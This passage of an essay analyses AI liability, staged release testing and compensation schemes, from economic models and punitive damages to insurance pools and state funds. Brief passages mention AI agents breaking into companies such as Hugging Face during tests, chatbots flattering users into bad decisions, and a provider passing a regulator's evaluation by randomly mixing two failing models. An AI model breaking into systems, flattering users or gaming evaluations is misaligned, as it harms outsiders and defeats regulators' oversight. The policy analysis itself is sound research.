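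The argument that users consent by accepting the terms of service is weakest for children. ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. Under the federal research rules, a committee would limit the risks to a child even if the parents agreed, and researchers would usually need the child's agreement too. The age rule in the terms of service provides neither safeguard, and a child can break it by entering a false age. American law also generally lets children cancel contracts, because children are not expected to judge the terms.

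According to Levy, OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and mostly use it for learning and other practical purposes. That is reassuring about the typical teenager, but a few could still be talking to it for hours. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT and a month after Adam Raine's parents sued.

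## Can liability alone make developers test enough?

In the May 2026 version of their economic model, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that leaving testing to AI developers and letting courts award damages afterwards would generally fail. A company that must pay for all the harm its product does has a good reason to look for faults before a large release. For AI, that reason is generally not strong enough in their analysis, mainly because developers may honestly believe that their systems are safer than they are.

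### One developer and 100 households

The model has two periods, the short run and the long run. In the short run, a developer that has finished an AI system chooses how many households may use it, without knowing how much that use will harm everybody else. A small first release works as a beta test, because it may reveal the harm. In the long run, the developer sells the system to everyone or withdraws it.

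Let $N$ be the number of households, and $g$ the net benefit to a household that uses the system, after subtracting any harm it expects to suffer from its own use. Let $h$ be the harm that each user is expected to cause to each person, including people who do not use the system. Finally, let $\chi$ (the Greek letter chi) be the share of that harm that the developer feels: 0 if it feels none, and 1 if it suffers as much as one household. Society gains from releasing the system to everyone at once if

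$$g \ge (N+\chi)\times h$$

Suppose there are 100 households, each user gains a net \$10, and the developer suffers the same harm as one household. Each user then harms 101 parties, so society should release the system at once only if $h$ is below $10/101$, or about \$0.099. The developer is the only seller and can charge each user the full \$10, but it bears only its own harm. Without regulation, it will release the system at once even if $h$ is as high as \$10.

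If the developer has to compensate every household, it bears the whole cost of the harm, so its limit falls to \$0.099 and its interests match society's. Liability alone is then enough. But a developer acts on its own estimate of the harm. If that estimate is half of society's, the developer will release the system at once even when society's estimate is as high as \$0.198.

Liability to other people also leaves out harm that users do to themselves without noticing, as when a chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision. Suppose a system is worth \$14 to a user but misleads him in ways that cost him \$4. If he doesn't notice that cost, he will pay \$14, and a developer liable only to others will accept an $h$ of up to \$0.139, while society's limit is still \$0.099.

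### How many people should a test expose?

When the expected harm is above society's limit, a small test may still be worthwhile. Let $\mu$ be the number of households in the test and $\kappa$ the number needed to reveal the harm for certain. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a smaller test reveals it with probability $(\mu/\kappa)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is one half, a test with a quarter of $\kappa$ households has a 50% chance of revealing the harm.

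They then compare the value of knowing the harm with the cost of finding out. The ratio $\Lambda$ (lambda) is the average later gain per household from releasing the system only after a good result, divided by society's expected loss on each household in the test. If the long run matters more than the short run, $\Lambda$ rises in proportion. The best test size is

$$\mu=\kappa\times\min\left\{\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},\,1\right\}$$

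At this size, adding one more household would do as much expected harm as the extra chance of learning is worth.

Suppose the system is either harmless or does \$0.40 of harm per user to each person, and society thinks the two equally likely. The expected harm is then \$0.20, and society expects to lose $101\times0.20-10=\$10.20$ on each household in the test. If the test shows that the system is harmless, each household gains \$10 in the second period. The chance of that is one half, so the average gain from knowing is \$5. If both periods count equally, $\Lambda$ is $5/10.20$, or 0.49. With $\kappa=50$ and $\alpha=0.5$,

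$$\mu=50\times\left(\frac{0.5\times0.49\times100}{50}\right)^{2}\approx12$$

A test on 12 households has a 49% chance of revealing the truth. If it reveals nothing, society should give up the system, because the expected harm is still too high. If the long run counted twice as much as the short run, the best test would include 48 households.

### Honest optimism

Now suppose the developer thinks the system has only a 25% chance of being harmful. Even with full liability, it expects to lose just \$0.10 on each household in the test, so it tests on all 50. It tests more than society wants, mainly because it underestimates the compensation it will owe.

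The table compares several rules in this example. The last column gives society's average net gain over both periods. That figure would be zero if the system were never released.

| Rule | Households in the first release | Society's average result |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | −\$2,040 |
| Full liability, developer shares society's beliefs | 12 | +\$123 |
| Full liability, optimistic developer | 50 | −\$10 |
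| Liability only up to the developer's revenue, shared beliefs | 100 | −\$520 |
| Test limited to 12 households, then a regulator's approval | 12 | +\$123 |

A regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the harm, so that the developer's optimism no longer reduces the bill. But an optimistic developer also expects the test to go well, so it values testing too highly. If the regulator charged \$20 per user, its estimate of the harm, the optimistic developer would test on 28 of the 100 households. A tax of \$25.20 would reduce this to 12, but a developer that shared society's beliefs would then test on only five.

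The regulator would therefore need a different tax for each developer, based on that developer's private beliefs. Asking developers what they believe would not help, because optimists would owe more tax, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

A limit on the size of the test avoids the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than society, so every developer wants to test on at least 12 households. A limit of 12 makes them all test on exactly 12. The regulator then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Required testing followed by approval is the better policy in the model because the regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm, not the developer's.

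This policy does not compensate anyone. Guerreiro and colleagues add up everyone's gains and losses and treat payments between people separately. A government that adopted the policy would still have to decide what to do for people hurt in the test.

### Developers that cannot pay

Liability can fail even when the developer and society agree about the risk. Suppose the developer can lose no more than it earns from sales. If the system proves harmful, the developer owes \$40 per user but can pay only \$10, so it expects to pay \$5 per user instead of \$20. After subtracting its own share of the harm, it still expects a profit of \$4.80 per user, so it releases the system to all 100 households at once. Testing with approval still works because it does not depend on how much the developer can pay.

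In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues recommended requiring tests and holding developers liable for harm, without also requiring government approval for release. They reasoned that once a test had revealed the harm, even a developer with limited funds would withdraw the system, because selling it would cost the developer all its revenue. Required testing would also delay safe products, but the loss would be small if the test were short compared with the product's life.

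The 2023 paper also gave a reason why approval alone falls short. In it, the developer chose how novel to make its system, and more novelty meant more uncertainty about harm. A regulator could block the worst systems, but the developer would still build something too risky because it would not pay for the harm done by approved systems. In the 2026 version, the system already exists, so the developer does not choose how novel to make it.

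The 2023 version, by contrast, assumed that everyone agreed about the risks and that even a tiny test would fully reveal the harm. The two papers reach different conclusions because they study different problems. Governments face both problems, since developers can be overconfident and can also choose what to build. This is a reason to combine approval with liability, and the newer paper does not show that approval makes liability unnecessary.

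In 1984, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made a more general case for using both liability and regulation. Liability deters too little if injurers cannot pay in full or if victims never sue. The weakness of regulation is that officials do not know how dangerous each firm is and have to write a rule for the typical one. Shavell recommended a minimum standard for everyone in addition to liability, set lower than it would be if regulation were used alone.

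The regulator might require the clinic's prescription software to be tested on at least 600 old requests. If the supplier knew that many of the clinic's patients had kidney disease, liability would give it a reason to run tests that the regulator had not thought to require.

Shavell's point about victims who never sue matters a great deal for AI tests, because victims may not know they were harmed. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. If only one in ten of the harmed households in the example sued, a developer with plenty of money would release the system at once even if $h$ were as high as \$0.91, nine times society's limit.

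### What the model takes for granted

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so in their model the regulator's estimate of the risk is correct by definition. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is harmful, but the evidence supports 10%. The best choice would be to release it at once. Instead, the regulator lets only 12 households use it, and there is a 51% chance that the test reveals nothing and the regulator bans a system that is probably harmless. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works better when developers know much more than officials and the two sides broadly agree about the risk.

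The regulator also needs rules that companies cannot easily get around. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can observe only a system's behaviour on a limited sample. Suppose a system must score above 80% on each of two tasks. One model scores 95% and 75%, another 75% and 95%, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of them at random would average 85% on both tasks and pass, without improving either model. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can keep out every bad provider while admitting every good one only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails.

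The model's assumption about learning also favors testing. With $\alpha$ below 1, the first few households always provide enough information to justify some test. But for a rare injury, doubling a small test roughly doubles the chance of seeing a case, so the first households are no more informative than later ones. If learning worked that way in the example, each household in the test would bring \$10 of later gains on average and cost society \$10.20, so society would do better to drop the system without testing it.

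A fixed cost of testing has a similar effect. The test on 12 households is worth \$123 on average, so it would not be worth running if setting it up cost \$150. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out such costs but note that they would cause some systems to be neither tested nor released.

Finally, testing is useful in the model because the developer can withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, the rule is to allow the system when the expected harm is below \$0.099 and otherwise forbid it. This rule suits an AI system that thieves might copy during the test. The clinic's software is an intermediate case, because the clinic can switch it off but cannot undo a crash.

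*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies decisions that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only afterwards. It identifies conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. Such a promise makes more sense for a merger than for software that a clinic can turn off in a minute.

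### When other people share the benefit

Full liability can also discourage good products. The developer in the example charges each user the whole \$10 benefit, but most companies capture only part of what their products are worth. If the developer could charge only \$5, full liability would make it hold back once $h$ passed \$0.05, although society would accept an $h$ of up to \$0.099.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability with a regulator's power to approve a product before sale and its power to order the product's withdrawal. In their model, a company does research, then decides whether to launch, and keeps learning while the product is on sale. If the company captures the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one leads it to make the right decision at each step. But if other people share the benefit,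 full liability makes the company give up on research too soon.

A power to order withdrawal discourages research less, because it takes no money from the company while the product is on sale. It may also make the company more careful before launch. If research is cheap, the company will gather more evidence first to reduce the risk of an early withdrawal.

When the benefit to others is small, Henry and colleagues would combine approval and withdrawal with enough liability to stop companies from pursuing weak projects. When the benefit is large, they would remove liability and make approval easier. They mention COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers received legal protection from several governments.

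This argument might justify limiting liability for an approved product with large public benefits, but not for harm caused by testing. In this model, research only costs the company money, and all the harm comes after launch. The argument therefore gives no reason to excuse a developer whose test injures a cyclist, or to grant the protection that a developer of medical AI might seek during its trials.

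### A limit that moves

A regulator may not know how much the developer can learn, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case. Under that rule, the developer pays a fixed fee and then nothing more until it reaches a hard limit on how far it may develop or spread the technology.

The developer in their model always wants to go further than the regulator. If bad news persuades even the developer to stop, the regulator would want to stop too, and a charge for each further step would only distort that decision. The hard limit matters when disasters are rare, because each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, and it may keep going when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that worst-case losses can grow without bound if there is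 no limit.

They think liability would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the harm may appear only in the distant future and may cost more than the company can pay. They compare this with the 2008 financial crisis, when limited liability encouraged banks to take excessive risks.

The regulator should adjust the limit as it learns, using only its own evidence, because otherwise developers would have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. California did something similar when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left them on city streets. In a later version, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) add that a regulator would not have to commit to such a rule in advance, because following it would remain in the regulator's interest.

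Both this model and the one by Guerreiro and colleagues seem to support regulatory sandboxes, but there is little evidence from real ones. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that they appear to help participating firms, but available studies do not show whether they have improved regulation or whether the resulting products have benefited anyone else. A sandbox that relaxes rules without limiting the number of people exposed also lacks the feature mainly responsible for the results in both models.

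### Punitive damages for a narrow escape

A disaster could be so large that the damages would bankrupt the developer. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that the developer would then have no financial reason to care whether the disaster got even worse. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of disaster, the developer should pay punitive damages for that risk on top of ordinary compensation.

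Suppose a hacking test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing \$10 trillion of damage, which nobody could pay. The expected loss is \$10 million. The same carelessness also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller break-in that costs an outsider \$2 million. For the developer to expect to pay for both risks, a court would have to collect the \$10 million in the 1% of tests that end in a break-in:

$$\frac{0.000001\times\$10\text{ trillion}}{0.01}=\$1\text{ billion}$$

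The developer would owe \$2 million in compensation and \$1 billion in punitive damages. It would then be worth spending up to \$10 million more on a precaution that removed both risks.

American courts could not easily award such a sum. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that current law generally requires proof of negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages. In 2003, the US Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they would be 500 times the compensation.

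The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. With estimates that far apart, one respectable witness could justify \$100 million and another \$10 billion.

Weil's plan would only partly solve the problem of optimistic developers. The court would use its own estimate of the risk of disaster, so a developer's belief that disaster was unlikely would not reduce the award. But if the developer also thought small accidents were unlikely, it would still expect to pay too little.

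According to Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use liability mostly to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem of frontier AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people. That is true in principle, but it depends on whether courts can put a price on those risks.

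Another objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster less likely. For example, they could block only the kind of break-in that victims tend to notice. In a discussion of his proposal, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He would give the most weight to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of disaster, but a court would need good technical evidence to identify them.

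Some disasters may come without any smaller accident first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with these. He also accepts that it cannot make a leading developer pay for harm that its rivals cause by rushing to catch up.

By February 2026, when Weil spoke at Harvard College, his framework included strict liability and required developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. They would have to buy that insurance before anyone was hurt, so even Weil's plan does not rely on lawsuits alone.

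## How could people harmed by tests be compensated?

An injured person can win in court and still get very little, because the company that ran the test may have no money left. This nearly happened after a London drug trial in 2006. It may now happen to people with claims against Character.AI, the chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

### Six volunteers and a £2 million policy

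The German company TeGenero hoped its antibody TGN1412 would treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and leukaemia. In March 2006 six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital became the first people to take it. Parexel, an American firm, ran the trial for TeGenero, and each man earned £2,000, according to 4NI.

Within an hour the first men had severe headaches, vomiting and fever. By the next day all six were in intensive care, and their organs then began to fail, according to Leigh Day, a law firm that represented four of them. They all survived, but the worst injured spent four months in hospital and still needed toes and fingertips amputated, BioWorld reported.

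TeGenero had insured the trial for £2 million, or about £333,000 per man. PharmaTimes' *London drug trial victims get compensation* reports that the company first offered £5,000, with a clause that would have barred the men from suing for a year. After they refused, it paid four of them £10,000 each without conditions. That summer TeGenero, which owed the men money, became insolvent because no investor would fund it after the trial.

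The insurance was still in place, but after a year the men had received only £10,000 each, according to The Pharma Letter. Their lawyers feared that some might later develop cancer or autoimmune disease, which could cost far more than the policy would pay. So they turned to Parexel, which was solvent but denied liability. The British medicines regulator had found that the reactions were not caused by any error in making or giving the drug.

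The lawyers therefore had to argue that Parexel had been careless in other ways. Their main complaint, according to PharmaTimes' *Window is open for compensation in TGN1412 case* (2007), was that the men did not get high-dose steroids until public hospital staff took over. The lawyers also asked why Parexel had dosed the men a few minutes apart, when experts advised waiting hours. Leigh Day eventually won compensation for its clients.

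These men had unusually strong claims, because everyone knew who had run the trial and nobody seriously doubted that the drug had made them ill. Even so, to be compensated they needed a second company that could pay, and they had to explain what that company had done wrong.

### Character.AI's creditors

Character.AI's chatbots were on general release, so the people they allegedly harmed were customers, not trial volunteers. But its bankruptcy shows what can happen to claims against any AI start-up. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026). Kentucky sued the company the same month, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports.

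Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with more than \$50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Lawsuits were only part of the problem. The company's own figures, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), show that it was losing \$8–9 million a month in August and had spent \$56.1 million on computing since January.

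*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two buyers. Smirks and Pangs would take over the platform for a bid worth more than \$32 million, and Disney would pay \$20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The first bid included \$24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the buyers would pay \$44.7 million in cash, which is less than Character.ai owed when it filed for bankruptcy. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

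Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer will generally get the chatbots without responsibility for harm they have already done. Injured people would have to claim against whatever money stays in the old company. Secured lenders are paid first, along with the lawyers and bankers who handle the bankruptcy. People with injury claims usually share the remainder with other ordinary creditors. If \$20 million remained for \$100 million of claims from this whole group, a family with a \$5 million judgment would get \$1 million.

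The families may receive more than that if Google or an insurer pays them. But not every small developer has a partner like Google that could pay victims.

### Six ways to pay

The table compares an ordinary lawsuit with five alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | Speed | Effect on the tester's care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit alone | The tester, if it can | Usually fault or a defect, and causation | Often years | Strong for rich firms, weak for poor ones |
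| Compulsory liability insurance | The tester, through premiums | The same | Faster if the insurer accepts the claim | Good if premiums reflect precautions |
| No-fault cover for trial participants | The sponsor or its insurer | That the trial caused the injury | Fast if the cause is clear | Fairly good, because the sponsor bears the cost |
| Vaccine-style levy | Buyers or firms across the industry | A listed injury within a set time, or causation | Often years in the US scheme | Weak if everyone pays the same rate |
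| Nuclear-style layers | The operator's insurer, then every operator, up to a cap | That the accident caused the loss | Emergency money within days, the rest over years | Operators watch one another, but the cap limits what they can lose |
| State fund | Taxpayers | That the test caused the injury | Depends on the design | Weak, unless the state recovers money from careless firms |

### Insurance the tester has to buy

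If testers must carry insurance, people harmed by a test can be compensated even when the tester cannot pay. Compulsory insurance can also make a small firm more careful. California requires insurance, or an equivalent guarantee, for self-driving cars, but Utah did not require it of Doctronic.

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's prescription software has \$10 million, and its trial has a 2% chance of causing \$40 million of harm. A precaution that costs \$300,000 would halve that chance. Without insurance, the supplier can lose only its \$10 million, so the precaution saves it 1% of that, or \$100,000 on average, and it won't spend \$300,000 to save \$100,000. If the law requires the supplier to insure against the full \$40 million, and the insurer charges the expected loss, the precaution cuts the premium from \$800,000 to \$400,000, which is a bigger saving than the precaution's cost.

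This works only if the insurer can tell whether the supplier took the precaution. If the insurer cannot, it will charge the same premium either way, and the supplier will skip the precaution to save the \$300,000. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Liability insurance also requires the cyclist to prove that the clinic or supplier is liable, since otherwise the insurer owes nothing. A 2018 British law avoids this problem for self-driving cars. When an insured car that the law covers causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and may then recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim isn't involved in the companies' dispute about fault. The same rule could apply to other AI tests if there is an insurer to pay.

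### What trial sponsors owe their volunteers

The EU requires every member state to have a system for compensating people injured in drug trials, usually through insurance. According to *A python's embrace?* (Winters, 2026), such duties spread over the past 50 years because lawyers and ethicists came to think it unfair that injured volunteers had to prove negligence. International ethical guidelines now call for free treatment and compensation "regardless of fault".

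In the Netherlands, for example, the *Aspin* trial tested whether patients should stop taking aspirin before back surgery. Its insurance covered up to €750,000 for each participant and €5 million for the whole study, for injuries that appeared within four years of the trial's end. At 2006 exchange rates, TeGenero's policy offered about a third less per man, for a trial of a drug that nobody had taken before.

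EU law imposes a similar duty for trials of medical devices. These rules cover only people who take part in a trial, so they would protect the clinic's patient if the software counted as a medical device, but not the cyclist.

US law imposes no general duty to compensate people injured in research. Researchers often have to tell volunteers whether they would be compensated for an injury, but the answer can be no. Some institutions pay voluntarily. The University of Washington has run a no-fault plan since 1979. Winters reports that the plan provides free care at the university and caps payments at about \$10,000, and that claimants must give up the right to sue.

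Compulsory insurance can also make trials more expensive and delay them. Winters studied an Oxford-sponsored trial that tested whether an old malaria drug could prevent COVID-19. Extra insurance policies cost over £110,000 and delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries. The delay probably did more damage than the expense, which came to about £24 for each of the 4,652 participants. Only two countries were recruiting by the time vaccines arrived. A law on AI tests should let one policy cover several sites so that small trials don't spend months collecting insurance certificates.

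People may also fail to claim. *High Rate of Awarding Compensation for Claims of Injuries* includes a Japanese survey of 115 trial volunteers, of whom 19 reported an injury and three received compensation. Some of the other 16 had no medical costs or had injuries unrelated to the drug, but up to nine may have qualified and received nothing. The survey was small and most injuries were minor. The cyclist may be even less likely to claim than these volunteers, who at least knew they were in a trial.

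### The vaccine levy

In the early 1980s American parents brought a wave of lawsuits over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By 1984 only one American company still made it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault scheme, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A tax on each vaccine dose funds the program, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

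A claimant has to file a claim with the programme before suing a vaccine manufacturer. An official table lists injuries known to follow each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a claimant's injury matches, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government shows another cause. Other claimants have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to \$250,000 for pain and suffering. It also pays the legal fees of many claimants who lose.

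By 2025 the programme had decided about 25,000 claims, compensated about 12,000 of them and paid more than \$5 billion. That is a good record compared with ordinary lawsuits, which few injured people could afford to bring. But many claims have taken years, although Congress wanted decisions within 240 days.

The table of injuries matters more than the no-fault rule. The United States has a separate taxpayer-funded scheme for COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency treatments, which is also no-fault. But it requires strong scientific evidence of causation, gives people only a year to apply and does not pay their lawyers. By mid-2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims related to COVID-19 and paid fewer than 100.

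A levy on AI tests might be affordable if the tests resembled the clinic's. Suppose a country runs 1,000 trials a year with 500 people in each, and one person in 10,000 suffers an injury that costs \$500,000. That makes 50 injuries a year, and the fund needs

$$50\times\$500{,}000=\$25\text{ million}$$

before administration. Each trial would pay \$25,000. A flat levy gives nobody a reason to be careful, though, so the fund should charge riskier trials more and raise the rate for firms with bad records.

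Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, proposed a compensation fund for harm caused by AI in general, modelled on the schemes that protect bank customers. The AI industry would pay at least part of the cost. The fund would cover people who had little chance of winning compensation in court because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because suing would cost too much. Ordinary law would still apply to everyone else.

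### Layers of nuclear insurance

A levy that raises \$25 million a year could not pay for a disaster. The United States planned for one at its nuclear plants with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor site must buy \$500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about \$166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is

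$$\$0.5\text{ billion}+95\times\$0.166\text{ billion}\approx\$16.3\text{ billion}$$

Operators owe nothing above that limit, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. Operators also give up many of their usual legal defences in a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

The first layer can pay quickly. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days. The second layer is slower. Each operator pays at most about \$25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

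Since every operator may have to pay for one operator's mistake, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. The industry set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, because it limits what an operator can lose however bad the accident gets. It could also be far too low, since compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit.

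Five frontier developers would have to promise more than \$3 billion each to create a pool as large as the nuclear industry's. The richest might be able to do so. But nuclear operators also need a licence and undergo government inspections, and American AI developers do not. Capping AI developers' liability without adding those controls would limit what they owe for harm without subjecting them to the same supervision as nuclear operators.

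### Tran's case for a state fund

Ha-Chi Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) proposes that the government should pay people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, regardless of fault. Tran compared five schemes, in the EU, Britain, Utah, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. None clearly makes the government share the cost of an injury. Utah's scheme excludes government liability, and the others do not address it.

Tran gives four grounds for a state fund:

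- The state designs and supervises the sandbox, so it helps to create the risk.
- Victims would not have to show which of several companies was at fault, or explain a system that its own engineers may not understand.
- Small firms, especially in poorer countries, could take part without risking bankruptcy.
- People would trust experiments more if they knew that somebody would pay for an injury. Claims would also show regulators which products were dangerous.

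The first ground is the strongest, at least when the state relaxes a safety rule and then uses the results to write its laws. It also explains why the public should pay for an injury in a sandbox but not for every injury that AI causes. The second ground helps the cyclist a good deal, because waived rules can make negligence harder to prove. The third is an argument for a subsidy, and Tran calls the scheme "a form of innovation subsidy". A government could instead subsidise small firms' insurance, and the insurer would still have a reason to check their precautions.

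Tran models the fund on vaccine schemes, which spread from 28 national programmes in December 2019 to more than 130 countries in two years, mostly because of COVID-19. Congress set up the American scheme when vaccine makers were leaving the market, whereas Tran concedes that liability has not demonstrably held back AI and that there are few real cases to learn from. Vaccines also protect people who do not take them, while many products in a sandbox benefit only the company and its customers. In a later paper, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Tran calls the use of public money to underwrite such private risks an unresolved question.

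### Would taxpayers pay for carelessness?

If a state fund pays for every injury, a careless firm passes the cost of the harm to taxpayers. Tran replies that deterring carelessness and compensating victims are separate aims, and that other kinds of liability can keep firms careful even if those firms don't pay all the compensation. Tran also wants the fund to work alongside strict liability, so firms would not be fully exempt.

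The reply is right in principle, but a sandbox is a bad place to rely on it. The EU already protects developers from fines if they follow the sandbox plan in good faith. If a fund also paid for the injuries, they would risk little except their reputation and their place in the sandbox. The state could solve this by paying the cyclist promptly and then recovering the money from any careless firm. It could also make each firm pay the first part of every claim, like the excess on car insurance.

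Causation is a harder problem, because a no-fault fund still has to decide whether the AI system caused the injury. In the clinic example, 33 patients faint after 30,000 renewals, but only three of them faint because of the software. The fund gets 33 claims and cannot tell which three the software caused. If it pays only when the software more likely than not caused the injury, it pays nobody, since each claim has only a 9% chance of being one of the three. If it pays everyone, most of the money goes to people the software did not hurt. It could pay each person 9% of their loss, which would make the total about right but leave the three people the software hurt with a small fraction of what they lost.

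A list of presumed injuries, like the vaccine table, would help in some cases. For example, the fund could presume that the software caused the injury if it renewed a prescription despite a recent blood test result that weighed against it, and the patient fainted within a week. But the vaccine table is based on decades of evidence, and software is tested in a sandbox because such evidence doesn't exist yet. The regulator would have to base the first list on the injuries it feared, then correct it as claims came in.

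The fund would help least with the harms that most trouble Tran, who argues that single firms cannot compensate for discrimination, disinformation or the loss of privacy across a whole society. Tran may be right, but a vaccine scheme pays particular people for particular injuries. A fund could measure the loss of a person whom biased software wrongly refused a loan. If a chatbot makes a million voters slightly worse informed, the fund could not identify anyone to pay. Stopping the test is a better remedy than compensation for harms spread across society in this way.

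Tran deliberately leaves the fund's design to each country. A legislature would have to decide whether bystanders can claim, whether claimants may still sue, how much the fund pays, and whether it covers injuries after a product leaves the sandbox. Tran's argument seems to extend to products that a sandbox has approved. Covering those injuries would be far more expensive, because a product tested on 500 people might later reach millions.

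### Will anyone sell the insurance?

Compulsory insurance and no-fault cover for volunteers both usually need a willing insurer, and by 2026 some insurers were trying to avoid AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from certain policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general business policies. A clinic might therefore believe that its existing insurance covers a trial and discover that it does not only after someone has been harmed.

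Other insurers were selling cover specifically for AI. Tran notes that major insurers have piloted policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. These losses are relatively easy to insure because the victim and the amount are usually clear. In 2025, Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than it did at first. This suits a product with a known error rate, but a system on its first trial doesn't have one yet. The people testing it may therefore find cover hardest to buy, even though they need it most.

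For frontier developers, the difficulty is instead the size of the possible loss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to \$300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even \$300 million would pay for only a small part of the losses from a disaster on the scale that the nuclear pool covers.

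### Insurers as regulators

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer by inspecting factories, charging less for buildings with sprinklers, or refusing to cover firms that ignore fire rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these benefits outweigh the harm from moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

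Trout argues that insurance can make firms more careful only if two conditions hold. First, the firms must be too careless without insurance, since otherwise an insurer has nothing to correct. Trout finds several causes of such carelessness among frontier developers, including limited assets, a race for customers and overconfident founders. Second, the insurer must be able and willing to check what its customers do. Insurers often fail to do this. They may cut prices to win business, or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety.

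In this analysis, the case for insurance is strongest for catastrophes that harm people who are not the firm's customers. Customers harmed by a product can switch to another, so the firm already has a reason to improve it. Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer when the agents broke in, so it could not put pressure on OpenAI by switching products.

Trout therefore opposes requiring every AI company to buy some insurance. He would instead require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would all use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The mutual could be strict because no rival insurer could undercut it. The developers would also have a reason to want it to be strict, as nuclear operators do, because they would be paying for one another's disasters. Trout would not let developers meet the requirement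 by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

This is a sensible use of insurance, but the price would be largely guesswork. For \$1 billion of cover, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a total loss implies a premium of \$100,000, and a 1-in-100 chance implies \$10 million. Experts' estimates of extreme AI risks also differ by a factor of about 100. A mutual insurer could start with a guess and correct it later, since any surplus belongs to its members. But those members would be competitors, and they might prefer an insurer that did not ask too much about their unreleased models.

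Trout's plan would do little for the cyclist, because the clinic's supplier is not a frontier developer and a broken leg is not a catastrophe. Modest compulsory insurance for every trial on the public would help him more, with the insurer paying first and arguing about fault afterwards.
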